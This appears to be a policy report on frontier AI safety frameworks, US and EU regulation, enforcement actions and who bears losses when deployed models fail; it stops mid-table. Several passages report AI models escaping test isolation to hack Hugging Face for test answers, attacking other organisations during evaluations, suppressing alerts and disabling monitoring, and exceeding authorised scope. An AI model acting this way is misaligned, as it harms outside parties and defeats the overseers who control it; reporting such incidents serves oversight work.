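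The clearest evidence would come from a model that the old and new rules treat differently, such as an Anthropic model that reached the old threshold for protection against state-backed thieves before the company had that protection. If Anthropic trains and releases the model anyway because its rivals are no better protected, the public will have lost a safeguard or a delay because of the revision. If Anthropic holds the model back, the looser rule will not have changed what the company did.

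OpenAI's Critical-rated cybersecurity models may already be such a case. The beta framework capped the remaining risk at Medium, and version 2 does not cap it. Outsiders could tell whether the older rule would have stopped the release of GPT-6 Cyber only if they knew how much risk OpenAI thought remained and how the company would have rated it on the scale it abandoned in 2025.

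## Whether published commitments bind the developers

Loosening a commitment matters only if it constrained the company. Most frameworks began as voluntary promises that nobody could enforce, and the strictest promises in them remain voluntary and unenforceable. But some laws now require developers to publish a framework, and regulators have begun to treat safety statements as claims a company can be punished for getting wrong. The events of 2026 also show what developers did when their models became dangerous, regardless of what their documents required at the time.

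### What the laws require of a framework

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; developers that sign the Code's safety chapter write a framework and send it to the European Commission | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State attorney general |
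| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much as in California, with faster reporting of incidents | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent compliance audit | State attorney general |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework therefore violates state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

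SB 53 requires a framework to address subjects including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The act holds a developer to the current version of its framework but does not prevent it from weakening its commitments in a later one.

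California can most easily enforce the legal frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", so its rule on halting development at the Critical level falls outside its legal framework, as Anthropic's pause commitment did until February.

SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could apply that ban to statements outside the framework the law requires. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February without some of the safeguards its framework seemed to require, it argued that the framework was ambiguous. It would probably argue the same in court.

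The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to do harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether a model breaking into another company during a hacking test would count.

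New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to a summary by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Its rules on frameworks closely follow California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company's framework allowed it. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

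The audits Illinois will require could establish whether a developer follows its framework. They would not make the framework stricter, so a company with an undemanding one could pass easily.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law, and signing the Code is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year and keep them at or above the state of the art. Every update must include a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and the Commission receives an unredacted copy. Signatories also agree to develop, release or use a model only if its severe risks are acceptable. This amounts to a pause rule, although each developer decides what is acceptable.

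On paper, weakening a safety commitment is harder to defend in Europe than in California, because a developer would have to argue that the weaker text still matched industry best practice. The Commission has not yet tested this. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It was still assessing the answers when Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. California appears to have imposed no penalties under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months.

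### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

Regulators can also use consumer protection law, which covers voluntary promises as well as compulsory ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad authority over unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Under its long-standing test, a company deceives if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It has often applied the test to companies that broke their own privacy policies, many of which federal law did not require.

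Suppose a developer's framework says it tests every fine-tuned version of a model before release, and its sales pages refer customers to the framework. If the developer skips the tests and leaves the sentence in place, the statement is false and customers had reason to care about it. If it deletes the sentence and tells customers, the old promise no longer misleads anyone. If it deletes the sentence without telling them, its legal position is less clear. In 2004 the FTC brought a case of this type against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones, and it settled the case.

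A case over a safety framework would face obstacles that the privacy cases did not. People who hand over personal data plainly care what happens to it, but critics of Anthropic have not identified a business that bought its models because of the pause rule. The wording of frameworks is another obstacle, because a company that says it "may" or will "strive to" do something has made few claims that can turn out to be false. If regulators punish broken commitments, company lawyers will have a reason to write vaguer ones, and Stelling and colleagues already found much tentative wording in 2025.

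The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order like this could bind a developer more tightly than any safety framework, because the developer could not rewrite it alone.

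### The FTC inquiry and the California lawsuit

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and statements about privacy. A deception case would begin with the marketing materials, because the FTC would have to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

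On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. The inquiry also covers METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. By early November the commission had not announced formal action against either company or said that it had found a violation. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to the design of its models.

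Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do. He also said that logs of the incidents showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If the commission continues to hold that view, a developer will find it hard to excuse a broken safety promise by claiming that its model acted on its own.

California has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". The Unfair Competition Law covers "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices.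 Under that law, the attorney general does not have to show that any particular customer relied on the false statement, which removes one of the obstacles in an FTC case.

The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Ten thousand violations would total $25 million, a small sum for OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. If he wins that order, or OpenAI accepts one in a settlement, safeguards that the company now describes in blog posts could become enforceable in court.

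Bonta's complaint is mainly about present conduct. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents were getting out. Such a statement is easier to prove false than a promise about what a company will do if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the breach.

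Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. The suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and OpenAI's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If the company had investigated or published less, the attorney general would have had less to quote. Holding all developers to the same reporting requirements would reduce this disadvantage for developers that disclose more.

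The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### What the White House accord obliges

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An analysis published by Mondaq, a legal information service, describes four layers of control:

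1. Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including the risk that a model hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

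The signatories also agree to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and assigns no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not define who counts as an independent auditor, what an audit must test, or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Companies choose their own auditors and need not publish the results. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

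The FTC could still give the accord some force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a public commitment lets the commission act against a company that fails to honour it. An investigator can establish whether a company has hired an outside auditor and given the reports to a board committee, but would have to argue about whether its controls were "robust", the word the accord uses. Cato also asks whether a clean audit would protect a company from prosecution and what would happen if a new developer declined to sign. The accord addresses neither question.

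OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators show how a written commitment can also lower expectations. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements supported its obligations under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He worries that OpenAI mentioned only the accord because it was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

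The terms are stricter than those a company would face in writing its own report. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

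### The Hugging Face breach

Most of these investigations stem from an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that during it the models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. The company had tried to isolate the test, but the models found a way onto the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype and blocked researchers from accessing it. It also brought in outside security advisers, asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, and assigned a board committee to oversee the review. Bonta has since counted the breach as one of 80 known incidents.

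The breach weakens the case for trusting frameworks to prevent accidents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Good testing requires this, and most of the frameworks METR compared commit developers to measuring everything a model can do. These tests become more dangerous as models become more skilled, so a developer that promises to test thoroughly needs to promise just as firmly to contain the tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework had detailed rules on releasing dangerous models but much less detail on containing them during evaluations.

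### What the developers did in 2026

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic made six notable decisions about slowing, withholding or restricting their work. In each case, what had just happened can be compared with what the company's published framework required.

| Decision | What came before it | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest run on hold | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that the Astra model might be Critical | Safeguards during development once a model is Critical, a rating OpenAI had not yet given |
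| August: Anthropic halts outside hacking evaluations and suspends its riskier training environments | The discovery that Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests | No pause, since February |
| September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with limits on its cyber abilities | OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| September: OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got past network barriers | No specific rule for such an incident |
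| September: OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| November: Anthropic delays pre-training by about six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | No pause, since February |

Anthropic described its August measures, which lasted several weeks, in a post on the 31st of that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

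Astra is the best evidence that the written rules matter. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards because of the breach and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The threshold had defined the danger, and the level at which staff had agreed to act, before they faced a commercial decision. A significant number of Astra and hacking-related research projects stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

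The other decisions follow incidents more closely than the text. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relies on the company's own account. OpenAI also built a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A factory closes a production line after an accident for similar reasons, so OpenAI's response can be explained without a promise to outsiders.

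OpenAI told reporters in August that its measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. In November it gave the breach more weight, writing that it had significantly restructured its research systems afterward and that the breach had shown why it should not rely on isolation alone.

Regulators are a less likely cause of the August decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic made them before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, the accord was reached and California sued, though either company may have expected regulatory pressure. Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies pointed to their own pauses when they called for stricter rules. Their case for shared limits is stronger if they have already made sacrifices, and a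 company that is selling shares or raising money also benefits from looking careful.

These pauses were short; the longest with a stated length was about six weeks. They show that developers will stop for days or weeks without a binding promise, but not that one would give up its place at the frontier. OpenAI says it had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

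Each company also decided for itself when to stop, what to include and when to start again. No outsider could have ordered either company to stop or kept it from restarting. The list contains only what the companies chose to disclose, so a developer that found a similar problem and carried on would not appear in it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If published commitments bind developers, we would expect a developer to stop when a model crosses a threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong. Astra came close to being such a case, but the breach had happened only weeks earlier, so nobody can say what OpenAI would have done without it. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay of its next model, but no rule in its published policy required the delay either. If Anthropic published the higher internal standards behind the delay and kept to them when a later model fell short,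 that would be good evidence that a company's own standards can bind it without an accident.

Comparing developers would help to isolate the effect of incidents. Google's framework contains conditions for halting, yet the company released four Gemini 4 models while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's models might have met its standards, or it might have had no comparable incident, or had one and carried on. OpenAI claims that every major developer has found the same problem, so it matters which explanation is right. The federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents at once, so the government may soon be able to tell, though the public may not.

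If developers are cautious because of regulators or concern for their reputations, their caution will probably fade when that pressure does. The test would be how Anthropic and OpenAI handle a model of doubtful safety once the FTC has closed its inquiry and the share sales are over, particularly if a rival has just released a better model.

The companies' own records are the most direct evidence. Minutes and messages from August and September would show whether the people who ordered the pauses cited a clause in a framework, a lawyer's advice or a fault that engineers had to repair. They would also show whether a company wrote down its conditions for restarting before it paused, and whether it met them. The FTC has already demanded documents on the incidents, and California's lawyers can seek more if their case proceeds. Little of this may become public if the companies settle.

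From January 2027, when New York's law takes effect alongside California's, the developers' frameworks will offer another test of whether legal force helps bind them. Anthropic and OpenAI will each maintain one framework that a state can enforce and a voluntary one that it mostly cannot. If they keep weakening the voluntary frameworks but not the legal ones, legal force is probably part of the reason. If both weaken at a similar rate, the duty to publish a justification will have produced explanations without preventing the developers from weakening their commitments.

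## Who pays when a business deploys someone else's model

A state can fine a developer for breaking its legal framework, but the fine does not compensate a business that lost money because of the developer's model. That business has to recover its loss from its supplier, through a court or from its own insurer, and in late 2026 each route often leaves it with most of the loss. The main reason is the suppliers' contracts, which the rewritten safety frameworks did little to shape. OpenAI's standard terms already capped its liability in May 2025, nine months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

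### What suppliers promise

The supplier is the company that sells access to the model, which may be the developer or a cloud company, such as Microsoft, that also hosts other developers' models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the agreement that OpenAI offered business customers in May 2025 show the usual pattern. OpenAI has since updated its agreement, so some details may have changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the newer version to 1 December 2025.

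A warranty is a promise about a product that lets the buyer make a claim if it proves untrue. Anthropic does not warrant that its models are accurate. It supplies their output "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should check it. OpenAI does not promise accurate output either, but it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, which helps a customer if a documented feature does not work.

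Both agreements cap the supplier's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a business that spends $3,000 a month can recover at most $36,000. Anthropic's cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability, including when Anthropic could have foreseen the loss. Both companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, even when the total is below the cap. Anthropic excludes lost data and the cost of buying a replacement service as well.

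OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs those terms for customers outside Europe. In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but few accidents with AI agents would count as wilful.

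Google and Microsoft use similar terms. Google disclaims warranties as far as the law permits, according to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the October 2026 terms. Microsoft's standard customer agreement mainly promises a level of service, such as uptime, and normally compensates customers with credits when the service falls short.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
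|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on accuracy | Services match their documentation | None, as far as the law allows | Service levels |
| Usual cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
| Supplier covers claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer covers claims about | Its inputs; prohibited uses | Its applications and content; prohibited uses | Its data and applications; prohibited uses | Mainly its own data and prohibited uses |

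These are standard terms. A bank that spends millions of dollars a year can negotiate a higher cap, while a small firm usually accepts the terms online.

#### Indemnities that cover copyright

The protection that model suppliers advertise most is an indemnity against claims that a model's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023 Anthropic had joined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others in offering one. Google Cloud's indemnity covers claims over both its training data and the output. These indemnities don't cover a business whose agent deletes a stranger's records or refuses a valid insurance claim.

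The copyright cover also has gaps. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its output with technology it did not supply, and most business agents combine a model with other software. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose the cover if they ignore the company's filters or safety features. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes the cover conditional on required safeguards for customers who can configure the safety systems. Previews and trial features often have no cover, and Microsoft forbids customers from using its early access previews in live operations.

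The indemnities customers give are broader in some respects. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sues over an application the customer built. Anthropic's customers must indemnify it against claims related to their inputs or to a prohibited use. Neither company's liability cap applies to these indemnities. After an accident, a deployer can therefore owe its supplier an unlimited sum but recover no more than a year's fees from it. Tsalidis cites contracts like these as the reason for a model bill that would void such indemnities.

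#### Responsibility for agents

Under the service terms OpenAI updated on 13 November 2026, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give "dots and related agentic features", and are responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. They must also set limits, review the agents' actions and take responsibility for the agents' purchases. ConductAtlas lists this clause above a change dated 11 September, so OpenAI apparently added it after the Hugging Face breach.

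The clause applies equally to a customer that gave an agent too much access and to one whose agent went past sensible limits. OpenAI's service terms also override a customer's other agreement with OpenAI if the two conflict. A company that has negotiated better protection against agents' mistakes could lose it unless the negotiated contract says it takes priority.

Google has made similar changes. It added terms for agentic AI services in April 2025, according to Google Cloud's change log. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended its usage restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, and that customers now indemnify Google for breaches involving those agents.

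#### Changing or withdrawing a model

A supplier can also cause a loss by changing a model that worked. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it update its services but requires it to tell customers if an update materially reduces what the services do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that keeps every feature but changes how the model interprets an insurance policy would probably not count as a reduction, so OpenAI might not tell the customer about it.

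Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk, or that serving the customer would make them materially more expensive to provide, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. According to ConductAtlas, Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or an important function. But it can suspend a customer that does not correct a breach of its usage policy within 24 hours.

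Suppliers do not always point out changes to their terms. SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, found that Microsoft had removed a paragraph on copyright cover from its terms for Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications. Microsoft's description of the changes did not mention the removal. Customers still had the cover under another document.

The safety frameworks play no part in this. Anthropic's terms list the documents that form the contract, including its usage policy and price list, and describe them as the parties' "entire understanding" of the service. The Responsible Scaling Policy is not among them. A customer that chose Anthropic because of its pause commitment therefore had no evident contractual claim when the company removed that commitment. The customer would have had to argue that Anthropic had misled it.

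### Who the courts hold responsible

Customers who sue usually sue the deployer, because it is the company they dealt with. The best-known example began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. They could not, as another page on the site correctly stated, and the airline refused the refund.

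In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer, Jake Moffatt. The ground was negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relies on. The tribunal read the airline's defence as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. He was awarded about C$812 with interest and fees, and nobody sued the chatbot's supplier. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies to any business that uses a model to answer customers.

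*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is closer to the disputes that AI agents may cause. Families allege that the American health insurer used an algorithm to stop paying for elderly patients' care too early. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. These claims depend on what the insurer promised its members and how it handled their cases, so the families do not have to show that the algorithm was a defective product.

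*Mobley v. Workday* extends potential liability from the deployer to the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal "agent", meaning a company to which they had delegated part of their hiring. If only employers could be liable, a supplier could make discriminatory decisions for hundreds of them without being liable for any. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

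The rulings did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and no court appears to have done so since. They also leave employers liable for their own hiring. The theory fits Workday, which sold a tool for screening applicants, much better than it fits a frontier developer that sells general access to a model, because such a developer has usually not taken over any particular decision for its customers.

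The main cases against chatbot developers concern products they offered directly to the public. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that Megan Garcia could bring product liability claims over the Character.ai app's design. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component of the product. That part of the ruling came closest to holding a model's supplier responsible for another company's application. Character.ai and Google later settled, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

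In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They are suing for negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he broke its terms of use. Other families have since filed similar suits. There appears to be no verdict in the Raine case, and McCabe reported in autumn 2026 that courts had yet to fully test how existing law applies to AI.

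A warning can also protect a developer. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court's reasons included that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim. A business that repeats a model's false statement to its own customers cannot count on either defence, as Air Canada found.

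In all these cases the courts have held businesses responsible to their customers for the AI they use. They have also opened some ways to sue suppliers, but have not yet made a developer pay for a mistake by another company's agent. Even if a victim wins against a supplier, the supplier may use an indemnity to recover the money from the deployer, so the settled law on who is responsible to the victim only partly determines who pays.

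### What the new statutes change

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. The statute treats developers and deployers alike, and does not specify how they share a loss. It may matter most to deployers, because victims sue them first.

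The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does more to make suppliers liable. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules.

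Suppose a company builds a health app on a frontier developer's model and sells it under its own name, and a defect in the model injures a user. The app company is the manufacturer, and the developer may be liable as the maker of a component. The user can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the user, although the two companies can generally agree on how to divide the cost.

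The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A business whose records an agent has wiped has no claim, and neither does a deployer that has lost money compensating its customers. Lost income or a wrongly refused payment does not qualify on its own.

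The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with fault-based claims, which could have included claims for some of these losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own rules still govern fault-based claims.

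The EU AI Act regulates deployers but does not create a right to compensation. A business that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also report any serious incident it sees to the supplier and the authorities. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

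The delay gives deployers more time to comply, but it also postpones the suppliers' duties. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions that describe a system's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. Until the new dates, a deployer depends on whatever its contract requires the supplier to disclose. Once the deployer's own duties apply, breaching them could help a victim prove that it was careless. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it can also take on the supplier's duties.

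### What insurers cover and exclude

Most business insurance policies were written before companies used generative AI, and many do not mention it. If an ordinary policy covers a loss and does not exclude AI, the insurer may have to pay even though it never priced the risk. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. It would apply to almost any loss connected with the use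 of AI.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought regulators' permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the paper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused 10,000 losses at once. Insurers depend on most customers not claiming in the same year, but customers that use the same model may all claim together.

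The exclusions are optional and their wording varies, so two businesses with the same model and the same kind of policy may have different protection. An exclusion for content that generative AI produces might leave an agent's mistaken bank transfer covered, while an exclusion for any use of AI would not. A cyber policy may pay if an intruder takes over an agent but not if the agent makes a mistake on its own.

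Some insurers now sell the cover that others exclude. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies could pay legal costs and damages when an AI tool performed worse than in an initial assessment. If a tool had always been wrong one time in twenty, an ordinary error would not necessarily trigger a payment, but a fall in its accuracy could. AIUC, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

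This approach gives deployers a reason to test their agents and gives insurers information that developers' published frameworks do not provide. It also limits cover to systems whose performance can be measured. An agent that answers routine questions is easy to test against known answers, but one with broad access to a company's systems can fail in ways the test did not include.

### The claims agent that cost $5 million

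A home insurer in California uses an AI agent to decide small claims. It pays the model's supplier $200,000 a year, so the supplier's liability is also capped at $200,000. The insurer's own professional liability policy, which it bought from another company, excludes losses from AI.

After the supplier updates the model, the agent starts to confuse burst pipes, which the insurer covers, with slow leaks, which it does not. Over several weeks it wrongly refuses claims from 250 households. The insurer already owed these households the cost of repairs, so the loss excludes that money. But the delay lets mould spread and forces some families into hotels, which costs an extra $20,000 per household on average, or $5 million in total.

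1. **The households claim from the insurer.** It broke the promises in their policies, and it cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously. If every household claims and wins, the insurer owes $5 million.
2. **The insurer claims from the supplier.** The supplier's indemnity covers only intellectual property. On terms like Anthropic's, the supplier never promised accurate decisions, and the insurer was responsible for deciding when a person should check them. If the insurer can still prove negligence or a breach of contract, an arbitrator may treat the payments to households as indirect losses and award nothing. The most the insurer can recover is $200,000.
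3. **The insurer claims from its carrier.** The exclusion applies, so the carrier pays nothing towards the $5 million and may also refuse to pay the insurer's lawyers.

The insurer ends up paying between $4.8 million and $5 million, plus its legal costs. The supplier, whose update set off the error, pays at most 4% of the loss.

The households could sue the supplier instead, since they never agreed to its cap. They would have to prove that the model was defective or that the supplier was careless, and most would find it easier to rely on their insurance policies. If they won, the supplier might recover the money from the insurer. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the claims agent would count as an application the insurer had built, so the insurer would have to indemnify OpenAI, and the cap would not apply.

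Now suppose only the insurance changes, so that the carrier covers mistakes by AI agents up to $5 million and the insurer pays the first $250,000 of any loss. The households still recover $5 million, of which the insurer pays $250,000 and the carrier pays $4.75 million. The carrier can then take over the insurer's claim against the supplier, but it gets only the rights the insurer had, so it could recover at most $200,000. Nearly all of the loss has moved from the deployer to its carrier, which will probably charge more for the next policy.

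Changing the supplier's contract gives different results.

| One change | Insurer pays | Supplier pays | Carrier pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 million to $5 million | Up to $200,000 | Nothing |
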